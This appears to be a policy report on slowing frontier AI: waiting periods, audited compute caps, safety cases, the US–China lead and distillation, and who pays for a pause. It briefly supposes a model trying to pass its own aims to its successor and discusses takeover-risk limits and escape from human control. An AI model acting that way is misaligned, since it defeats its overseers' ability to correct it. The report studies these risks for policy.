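Nobody can check the model against a real takeoff. Even within the AI Futures Project, median forecasts for fully automated software engineering, an earlier milestone, range from 2027 to 2030. Lifland uses the short delays to argue for stronger measures, so results from researchers who oppose a slowdown would be a useful comparison. If AI contributes less to research than it does in the model, a waiting period delays progress less. The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to cause little delay.

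Whether a few months is enough depends on how long the safety problems will take to solve. Lifland believes it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and he would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices.

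### Money lost and time gained

The amount a company loses is a poor measure of how long it delays dangerous capabilities. In the earlier example of a new model that raises Anthropic's revenue by 10%, releasing the model 27 to 42 days late costs $330 million to $510 million in margin. If the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, Anthropic loses $110 million to $255 million for each day of postponement.

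A 14-day wait costs less at first, because Anthropic can sell the new model immediately and no chips sit idle. But if slower research delays the next model by 14 days, Anthropic would lose about $170 million in income at the same $12 million a day, between a third and a half of what it loses from the pretraining delay. The Superhuman AI Researcher would also arrive about two weeks later. This comparison is rough because it counts only one delay, while the rule would apply to every model, and losses would add up if several later models were late.

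The comparison also leaves out the security and alignment work that Anthropic is doing during the pretraining delay. A pause can be worthwhile for a company that wants to protect one model, even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. A government that wants more time before AI can automate research would probably gain more from a waiting period.

### How a compute cap would work

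To enforce a compute cap, outsiders need to know what a company runs on its chips. Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a database of every job it runs and the chip-hours each one uses. For a research job, the company would record who owns it, when it ran, and which chips, code and data it used. If an AI agent started the job, the record would identify the agent. Auditors could use the same records to check whether a new model had started research jobs before its waiting period ended.

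The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. If a newer chip does three times as much work as an H100, 1,000 hours on it count as 3,000 H100 hours. A company that set this ratio too low for its newest chips and used them mainly for research would appear to do less research than it did. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

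Next, AI software and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training better models, experimenting with algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and using models internally for any of these purposes. It also includes research that improves both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases are unclear, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as it covers all work that greatly improves capabilities.

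In an example illustrating the result, an invented company without a cap uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities, with 64% going to research and 2% to customer requests that it later uses in training. Another 19% serves other customer requests, 4% runs software that checks for misuse, 4% goes to other research and 7% is idle. With a cap, the capabilities share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

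An outside auditor would check the company's records. Every two weeks, the company might publish how it divides its research compute, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, weighted toward larger projects. Outsiders could then judge whether it was classifying projects honestly.

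Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures somewhere that false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies prepare under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully themselves.

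### Errors and loopholes

Dean and Larsen do not consider the basic version of their scheme reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong reason to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If this means 6% of all computing power, a company that reports a capabilities share of 20% might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. But the AI Futures Project has suggested limits that would leave only 5% for capabilities research, which is less than the possible error.

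Dean and Larsen worry most about two loopholes. A company could run research on outside computers missing from its records, or it could misclassify capabilities work. Neither requires a deliberate lie, because staff under pressure to meet a target may gradually choose more favourable classifications. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies explicitly declare that they are doing neither. Executives might still lie, and employees might hide work from their managers.

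Serving customers can also contribute to research. The AI Futures Project warns that an outside firm could use a developer's model to produce training data and send it back to the developer. The project would require developers to stop buying AI-generated data and to stop training on customers' conversations. Auditors would have difficulty checking compliance for customers whose contracts prevent the developer from keeping transcripts.

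Companies might also disguise capabilities research as safety research. The AI Futures Project would make them publish the results and most of the code from their safety allocation, so that auditors don't have to judge the purpose of every experiment. A company that used the allocation for capabilities would then be paying for discoveries that its competitors could use for free. But companies might keep their best code out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The organisation suggests starting with an allocation of about 5% and raising it to perhaps 25% once the system works.

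### How long a cap lasts and what it costs

A percentage cap on capabilities research becomes weaker as a company adds chips. Cutting that research from 66% to 20% of the company's computing power initially leaves it with 70% less. If the company's total computing power grows fourfold in a year, as forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic implied for 2026, capabilities research will have as much computing power as before the cut after about ten months.

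Westover would avoid this by fixing the limit at zero or at 10% of what companies spent on computing at the end of 2026. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also recommends a hard cap on the total computing power used for research. It argues that such limits would be more effective and less harmful than a six-month pause in training, a moratorium on data centres or a tax on the text that models process.

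ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that even a large cut in research computing may slow progress less than its size suggests, because each step up in capability requires multiplying the computing power. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company's research computing falls to roughly its level of ten months earlier, but its researchers keep everything they have learned since then.

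Like a pause in training, a cap could raise a company's income in the short run. Anthropic spent about $107 million a day on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If it moved 46% of its computing power out of capabilities research, as the invented company does, it would free about $49 million of computing a day. About two-thirds of that would go to customers, who would receive roughly two and a half times as much computing power as before. Anthropic has more demand than it can meet, but probably not enough to sell all of the added computing power at current prices, so it would have to charge less. Its next models would also arrive later or be less capable.

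### Caps or proof of safety

According to Diario TI, Amodei instead wants a government agency to set capability thresholds and block the training or use of any model that passes one without matching improvements in safety. He does not specify in his essay where the thresholds should be. Westover describes a similar approach in which a company must present a safety case, an argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the case unconvincing, the company must stop development until it has dealt with their concerns.

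Safety-based rules can slow development when the extra time is most valuable. The AI Futures Project accepts that a constant compute cap gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak. Time gained later is worth more because models are then more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Safety-based rules also give companies a reason to fix particular faults. If staff catch a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor, the company needs to withdraw that model, whereas a cap would only require it to use fewer chips for research. A company might also choose a less efficient design that is easier to monitor if that let it proceed sooner.

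Westover replies that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable of serious harm, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies with billions of dollars at stake pressed them to approve. Apollo Research's inconclusive tests of Astra support his point. If OpenAI had needed an auditor's approval, the auditor would have had to approve or block the model without proof that it was either safe or dangerous.

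Applying numerical risk limits would still require judgement. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which each company may run a risk of irreversible AI takeover averaging about 1% a month. Over a year and a half, three companies at that limit would create a combined risk of about 40%. Assessors have no past takeovers to check their estimates against. If one assessor put a company's monthly risk at 0.5% and another put it at 2%, they would disagree about whether the company could continue.

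Compute caps are harder to apply unfairly than safety case requirements, because every company faces the same limit and an auditor can check it against records. An official could favour one company by accepting a weak safety case. Caps can also start before anyone agrees that a particular model is dangerous. Westover argues that by then, thieves may already have stolen the methods for building it. He also thinks a company would make its promises more credible to others by slowing down now than by committing to stop later.

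A cap is less precise, however. It slows harmless research along with dangerous research, and a company could still build a dangerous model with its remaining chips. It also would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the intrusion involved models OpenAI had already trained.

Much of the disagreement is about what to do first. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run system of risk limits ideal, but expects it to need more preparation than compute caps. Westover wants caps or waiting periods while researchers develop better ways to assess risk. Lifland also supports Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous training, although he expects disputes over the government's decisions. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) proposes combining resource limits, safety standards and limits on the speed of progress in sequence, although he thinks companies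 could game resource limits fairly easily.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first defining the point at which automated AI research becomes a severe risk. If research passed that point, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing models. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms, and their plan would avoid most of the cost if automated research never became that dangerous. But the plan depends on recognising the danger in time, which requires better tests than evaluators had for Astra.

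Companies could begin recording their chip use before this dispute ends. The AI Futures Project recommends trying out the verification methods now, ideally together with a requirement to use 5% to 20% of computing power for safety research.

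## Ground lost to rivals and to China

Waiting periods and compute caps slow only the companies that have to follow them. A US company that stops alone loses ground to domestic competitors with similar chips and the same customers, while a slowdown by all US companies could let Chinese developers catch up. The ground lost to China is harder to estimate because Chinese developers have far fewer chips but partly compensate by learning from American models.

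### Google's autumn releases

Google kept releasing models while Anthropic's next one waited for its January start. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Neon was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks and replaced one introduced on 1 October. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* puts the model third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with 61 points. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had 57, according to Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model*, although Opus 5.5 beat Neon on two other benchmarks.

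Anthropic still had the best public model. Its Fable 5.2 led the same index in late November with 65 points, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. Neon reached 61 only at its longest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis had changed its method that autumn, so comparisons with earlier scores can mislead.

Google charges $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input to Neon and $15 per million of output. Its larger Carbon model normally costs $4 and $20, but Google was offering it for $2 and $10. A job that used a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens on either model would cost $6 on Neon and $4 on the discounted Carbon. Google claims that Neon needs fewer tokens, which makes it 32% cheaper per task at its default setting. Artificial Analysis put the saving at about 17%. Discounts like the one on Carbon can draw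 customers away from a competitor whose next model is late.

Usage figures seem to show more directly whether customers are leaving, but a single day's figures prove little. Developers try a new model when it comes out, and some soon go back to the old one. Customers also switch temporarily because of discounts or shortages, such as the one that led OpenAI to close its $200 plan to new subscribers. Token counts are also hard to interpret, because one long task by an AI agent can use as many tokens as hundreds of short questions.

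Heavy use doesn't necessarily bring in much money either. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Chinese models frequently processed the most tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Yet 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

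Usage data from autumn 2026 could not show what Anthropic's pretraining delay cost, because the model would probably not have gone on sale until 2027 even without the delay. A better measure would be how much the same customers spend with each company in the several months after the model was originally due. The loss could be significant, since the delay lasts at least six weeks and Google replaced one of its models after about seven.

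### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Competitors can also affect how careful a company is with its own models. Rodriguez recounts that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

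There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, OpenAI protects the public less by refusing the same help, and it still loses customers. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the clause's conditions. If several companies adopted similar clauses, one careless release could lower standards across the industry, because each company could loosen its own standards and still be slightly stricter than the worst competitor.

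A law that set the same minimum for every US company would prevent this domestically, but a foreign release could still give OpenAI a reason to use the clause. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have been releasing near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

### How far behind Chinese models are

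Researchers usually measure China's lag by how long ago the best US model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The forward-looking gap is the time China would need to match today's best US model. It matters more for decisions about a slowdown but is less certain because it is a forecast.

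Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, US government testers put the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute tested only hacking ability, though NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents the result as a general trend.

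A single release can give a misleading impression of the gap between Chinese and US models. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, third in the world, and Axios suggested that America's lead might have collapsed. By mid-September, newer US models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the index, 18 points below Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware said the lag could grow to nine months because the US had restricted chip rentals and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

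These estimates compare models that the public can use. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the US lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### How much Chinese developers gain from copying

ChinaTalk argues that the US could slow down without losing its lead, relying on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading US companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute estimated that this advantage should give the US a lead of about 13 months, based on how AI abilities have grown with computing power in the past. It also estimated, partly from DeepSeek's experiments, that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months by copying through distillation. That leaves a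 lead of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI observes.

The figures are consistent with one another. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is then like gaining two doublings, or having four times as many chips, which is how 80,000 Hours describes the effect of distillation.

However, the result depends heavily on the 16-fold figure. In August the institute itself put the US advantage at about tenfold in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a fivefold advantage. The table converts each figure to months at the same rate of 3.25 months per doubling and compares it with Epoch AI's seven-month lag.

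| US advantage in computing power | Lead expected from chips alone | Copying needed to explain a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 16-fold (Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk) | 13 months | 6 months |
| Tenfold (Fist and colleagues) | 11 months | 4 months |
| Fivefold (AI Futures Project) | 7.5 months | about two weeks |

The three figures may not count the same chips, so the table shows only how much the estimate depends on which one is used. If the true advantage were fivefold, copying would explain almost none of China's position, and withholding American models would do little to slow Chinese developers.

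Fist and colleagues also cite a US industry estimate that countering distillation would add about seven months to the American lead. The estimate agrees with the institute's later figure, but US companies want the government's help against distillation and so have a reason to stress its effect.

Chinese companies copy on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Training on another model's output can work very well. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, Hindustan Times reports. It is less clear how much copying helps a developer that is already close to the frontier.

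Beren's *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on another model's answers mostly helps a model get started, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the benefits are uneven and can be very large for an ability the company has no system of its own to train.

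ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is probably larger than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. Followers can buy datasets and training tasks months later at a much lower price. They also learn which methods work without paying for the failed experiments, and some may steal secrets. A release delay would reduce some of these benefits more than others. For example, it would keep Chinese companies from querying a new model, but would not stop a researcher from describing a new method at a party.

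### A six-month release delay

Suppose a law required US companies to hold every new model for an extra six months before release but let them keep building and using new models internally. Chinese companies would then have to learn from models six months older. If this delayed their progress by six months, their lag behind the best US models would grow from seven months to 13. American customers would also be using models six months older, so the gap between the models on sale would still be seven months.

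If copying made no difference, Chinese companies would keep their current pace. They would still be seven months behind the best unreleased US models but only one month behind the best ones on sale.

| Progress China loses because of the delay | Lag behind the best US models, including unreleased ones | Lag behind US models on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 10 months | 4 months |
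| None | 7 months | 1 month |

The table leaves out the time US companies already hold models back, which would add about two months to the middle column. It also shows only the long-run effect. Chinese companies could still copy the US models already on sale when the law took effect, so the gap between US and Chinese products would shrink at first, before the lack of new US models slowed Chinese companies down.

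A longer delay would protect the lead less well, because ending copying can set Chinese developers back only by as much as copying had helped them. If copying saves them 6.5 months, a 12-month delay would leave them 13.5 months behind the best unreleased models but only 1.5 months behind the best models on sale. Shorter holds carry much less risk. US officials and legislators have considered government reviews of 14 to 90 days, which would narrow the gap between products by three months at most, even if copying made no difference.

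Compute caps, by contrast, also slow unreleased models. If US companies cut their research computing by 70%, as the company in Dean and Larsen's example does, a 16-fold computing advantage would shrink to just under fivefold, and the lead it provides would fall from 13 months to about 7.4. If Chinese developers still recovered half of the lead by copying, 3.7 months would remain. If copying still gained them the full 6.5 months, the US would be less than a month ahead. These estimates are rough because the 16-fold figure covers all AI computing, while a cap would cover only research. ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up a chunk of the lead but not all of it. With a cut this deep, that is likely only if Chinese companies gain less from copying as they get closer to the American models.

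None of this protects a single company that stops alone. Google and OpenAI have enough chips to keep improving their models without copying Anthropic's.

### Where the argument could fail

Anthropic and OpenAI are already making their models harder to copy by hiding the models' full reasoning and trying to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that this had cut the data collected for distillation by 90% to 99%. OpenAI said its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54% to under 1%. If these defences stopped copying completely, China's lag would grow to about 13 months if American developers faced no delay. A six-month delay would then not set Chinese developers back any further, so it would narrow the gap between products back to seven months.

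But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the model's reasoning protects its programming ability less well, because a customer's computer still records the files the model edits and the tests it runs. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies can train on these records and check the code by running it.

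The argument also depends on US companies continuing to use unreleased models for their own research. If the law banned this too, American research would slow and China would fall less far behind. If the law allowed it, the delay would not prevent accidents with internal models, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. Fist and colleagues also warn that a company could gain too much economic power if its internal models were far better than anything the public can use.

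A stolen model could end the lead at once. According to Fist and colleagues, AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced government hackers from stealing their models' weights. A theft would be worth more during a release delay, because the thieves would get a model that nobody else outside the company could use or copy yet.

China's supply of chips may matter more than any of this. Fist and colleagues estimate that existing controls on chipmaking equipment have helped give the US a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power. The US advantage in access to computing power is much smaller because Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more abroad. The White House said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Heffernan reports that China's embassy called such accusations entirely unfounded.

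80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The US government could therefore change the US lead considerably through its rules on chip sales and rentals. If Chinese companies doubled their computing power relative to their US competitors, the 13-month lead expected from chips would fall below ten months. The rental restrictions introduced in November should lengthen the lead, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Since these restrictions came at about the same time as the new defences against distillation, researchers will find it hard to tell which caused any growth in China's lag.

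### The case against slowing down alone

Opponents of a unilateral slowdown can accept most of these figures and still think the slowdown reckless, because seven months is a short lead. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, puts the lead at six to nine months and argues that every month counts. Estimates vary so widely that a government planning to use up six months of its lead might find that it had only four.

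That mistake could be permanent, because lifting the restrictions would not help American companies catch up if Chinese systems were already improving themselves faster. If the US government instead slowed development too little, it could still tighten the rules later, unless a disaster happened first. The opponents' case is therefore strongest for people who believe that self-improvement is close and that losing to China would be worse than the accidents a slowdown might prevent.

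China's present dependence on copying may also be a poor guide to what its companies would do without it. Beren thinks they copy mainly because it is cheap and convenient, and that Chinese experts could write training data of the same quality. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. A long shortage of American models might push Chinese companies to develop more methods of their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for companies with few chips to keep up, of which only faster innovation of their own could let them overtake the leaders. The founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has already banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly thought copying would narrow the gap but make it hard to surpass the original.

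However, Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect companies with few chips to find better methods faster than companies with many, since testing new methods takes computing power. China would also struggle to replace American chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes unreliable software and high manufacturing costs, and forecasts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

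The objection is also much weaker against modest restraints than against long ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%. But stopping all US training for a year could use up the entire US lead, which is why many supporters of a full stop want a worldwide agreement.

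The US could also lengthen its lead before using any of it. Fist and colleagues think that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could extend it to more than two years in the best case. 80,000 Hours notes that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in office. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that every month counts, though the claim may still be right.

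A longer lead might not settle the dispute, because nobody has agreed how long is long enough. Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian governments, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, several people in Washington told Qian that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with a slowdown, but none had a clear answer when asked how large. Unless officials decide in advance how many months they are willing to give up, they can always ask for a longer lead before agreeing to slow down.

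## Who ends up paying

A company stopped by a restraint falls behind its competitors and loses money, though it may not bear the whole financial loss in the end. It may recover some from customers, share some with suppliers that own its stock, or go bankrupt and leave its lenders unpaid. Economists call the final division of a cost its incidence.

### When a company can pass a cost on

The share of a new cost that customers pay through higher prices depends on how easily buyers and sellers can adjust. For a competitive market, the textbook formula is:

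Customers' share = Es ÷ (Es + Ed)

Es is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers expand output when the price rises by 1%. Ed is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers cut their purchases after the same rise. The side with the lower elasticity pays more of the cost because it finds it harder to adjust.

Suppose a rule requires monitoring software that makes every request more expensive to serve. If the rule applies to only one developer, customers can move to a rival, so the elasticity of demand (Ed) might be 10. With an elasticity of supply (Es) of 2, customers pay 17% of the cost and the developer's owners pay the rest. If the rule applies to every developer, customers can only pay more or use less AI, so Ed might be 1 and the customers' share rises to 67%. These elasticities are invented, and a market with a few large sellers does not follow the formula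 exactly, but customers should still pay a larger share when the rule covers everyone.

A company finds it harder to pass on the cost of a pause, because idle chips are a one-off loss that does not depend on how much it sells afterwards. If it was already charging the most profitable price, raising it would lose enough customers to reduce profit. A chip shortage does not help Anthropic pass on the cost either, because it cannot expand quickly and the price of its capacity already depends on what customers will pay.

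Customers lose from an industry-wide delay because cheaper and better models reach them later. According to Tom's Hardware, Fable 5.1's lower price and greater efficiency cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. A customer spending $1 million a month would pay about $250,000 more for each month that such an improvement was delayed. If only one developer stops, customers can often get a similar saving from another. ChinaTalk expects a US slowdown to hurt American developers but doubts that all their lost revenue would go to Chinese ones. Some customers would presumably keep using older American models and spend less.

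### Shareholders, lenders and suppliers

Shareholders own what is left after a company has paid everyone else, so they bear most of the costs it cannot pass on. The $540 million lost in the 30-day hold described earlier is about 0.04% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value at its listing. Taxpayers share the loss once a company pays tax, because a lower profit means a smaller tax bill. At the 21% federal rate, a $540 million loss cuts that bill by about $113 million.

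Investors may worry more about losing a lead than about losing a month's income. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts would call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. But shareholders would have little power to force a restart. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance investors' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

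Some of those shareholders, including Amazon and Google, are also suppliers. Amazon may own up to 12% of Anthropic and Google up to 14.99%, unless they waive the limits, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If both held the maximum, they would bear 27 cents of every dollar that shareholders lost.

The same companies have strong contracts as suppliers. By November, Anthropic had committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion regardless of use, although Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. Anthropic can end one of these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing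 Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Customers have committed far less to Anthropic, which had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn in June, Kahn reports.

A government order might not release a developer from such payments. Many commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an outside event, often including a government order, prevents it from meeting its obligations. But a ban on training would not stop a developer from paying rent or using the chips to serve customers, so a supplier could argue that the clause did not apply. An order closing the data centre would give the developer a better case.

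A right to payment is worth little if the company runs out of money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice the $70.7 billion of commitments due over the following year. It could easily survive a short pause, but a long one could make borrowing more expensive just as revenue fell. Google can defer some of the financing it has offered if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic may also pay some of its rent to the chipmaker Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes that convert into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that if revenue falls short of agreed conditions, the interest on these notes rises from 9% to 13% and Broadcom may convert them at 85% of the market price. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would cost Anthropic another $400 million a year.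 If Broadcom converted those notes, it would receive shares worth about $11.8 billion, and the other shareholders would bear the difference.

If Anthropic stopped paying altogether, Broadcom would also share the lenders' losses. In a $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if Anthropic still owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom would pay more if an industry-wide training ban had reduced the price of used chips. Nvidia has taken on a similar risk through a $6.3 billion order, agreeing to pay for capacity that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cannot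 sell before April 2032, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*.

### Customers, employees and households

A customer who loses access to a model may receive service credits, which are discounts on later bills. Software companies usually offer them for outages, limit them to part of the monthly fee, and exclude events outside their control. If a customer pays $100,000 a month and the limit is 10%, it can receive at most $10,000 in credits, even if its own product stops working. Withdrawing one model while others remain available might not count as an outage.

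Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, which protects them better. Those who agreed to multi-year minimum payments in return for lower prices have given up some of that freedom.

Employees at AI companies receive much of their pay in stock, so they lose money when shareholders do. Anthropic had 1.77 billion stock options outstanding in the autumn, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. AI company employees would keep their salaries during a short pause, but people who build data centres or make components may lose their jobs if orders stop.

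Households could pay through their electricity bills if a long ban left a new data centre underused after the local utility had expanded the grid for it. Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its own data centres, but IBTimes UK reports that the company was still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.

### Two stops in other industries

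In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The US Interior Department halted work on 33 deepwater wells in late May, although the operators of most of them had nothing to do with the accident. A judge blocked the order in June. The department issued another in July and lifted it on 12 October.

A federal report that September estimated that six months of the moratorium would reduce drilling companies' spending by about $1.8 billion and temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs along the Gulf Coast. BP, which was responsible for the well, set up a $20 billion fund for victims of the spill, but the fund did not cover losses from the moratorium. BP gave a separate $100 million to help unemployed rig workers. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that BP was not liable for other businesses' moratorium losses.

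Oil companies also fought with rig owners over the idle rigs. Anadarko claimed the moratorium released it from its contract to hire a rig from Noble, and Noble sued. The government did not pay the oil companies for the lost months, though it later offered a one-year extension on affected leases. ATP Oil & Gas, a smaller producer, blamed the moratorium when it filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

The Gulf drilling moratorium covered a whole industry in one region, but drivers paid little of the cost. Oil sells at a world price, so companies in the Gulf could not raise their prices to make up for the halt in drilling. Developers under a US-only training ban would also struggle to raise prices if customers considered foreign models good enough.

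The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX affected one manufacturer. Two crashes killed 346 people, and US regulators kept the aircraft out of service from March 2019 to November 2020. In January 2020, Boeing estimated its costs at $18.6 billion, made up of $8.3 billion in compensation and concessions to airlines, $6.3 billion in higher production costs and about $4 billion for disruption to its factories. Some of these costs came from the faulty design rather than the grounding, since Boeing would have had to repair the aircraft anyway.

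Boeing's owners bore most of the cost of the 737 MAX grounding, but airlines, suppliers and workers bore some of it. Southwest Airlines estimated that the grounding reduced its 2019 operating income by $828 million. It recovered part of its losses from Boeing and passed $125 million to its employees. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the aircraft's fuselages, announced about 2,800 layoffs in January 2020. Airlines could not easily switch to Airbus, which had years of orders to fill. A business that depends on one AI model could have the same problem if the developer's competitors had no spare chips. It would probably also have a much weaker claim to compensation than an airline that had bought aircraft.

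### Must the government compensate the owner?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If the government seized a developer's chips, it would normally have to pay for them. An order to stop a training run is different because the developer keeps its property and loses only one way of using it.

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains how courts approach claims under that clause. The paper is about laws that make companies disclose secrets, but the same tests would apply to a training ban. The developer first has to show that it owns property the clause protects. Model weights probably qualify as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognised as property in 1984.

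The court then asks whether the rule has removed all economically beneficial use of the property, which is normally enough by itself to make the rule a taking. A 90-day block would clearly not meet this test, because the developer could still use its chips and finish the model later. A permanent ban might destroy all the value of a half-trained model, but judges disagree about whether the test applies to anything except land. When the Supreme Court established the test in 1992, it said that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

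If some value remains, courts use a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above it, and New York refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court considered how much the refusal cost the owners, how far it upset the reasonable expectations behind their investment, and whether it resembled an ordinary seizure of property. The Court ruled that the city owed nothing, partly because the owners could still run the station profitably. Civitas Institute objects that a government should pay market value for whatever it takes, however much it leaves the owner.

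For a training run, the result could depend on what the court counts as the property. In the earlier $3 billion example, a 90-day block cost the developer between $1.6 billion and $3.4 billion. That is about a quarter to a half of the model's expected $6.6 billion margin, but at most 0.2% of the value of a company like Anthropic. In *Penn Central* the court looked at the whole property, including the station, which suggests a court would use the smaller percentage.

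A developer that began a training run while Congress was debating whether to allow such blocks would also struggle to show that a block had upset its reasonable expectations. A developer would have a better argument if the government had approved the run and then blocked it. In character, an order to stop a dangerous activity looks less like a seizure than taking the weights for the government's own use would.

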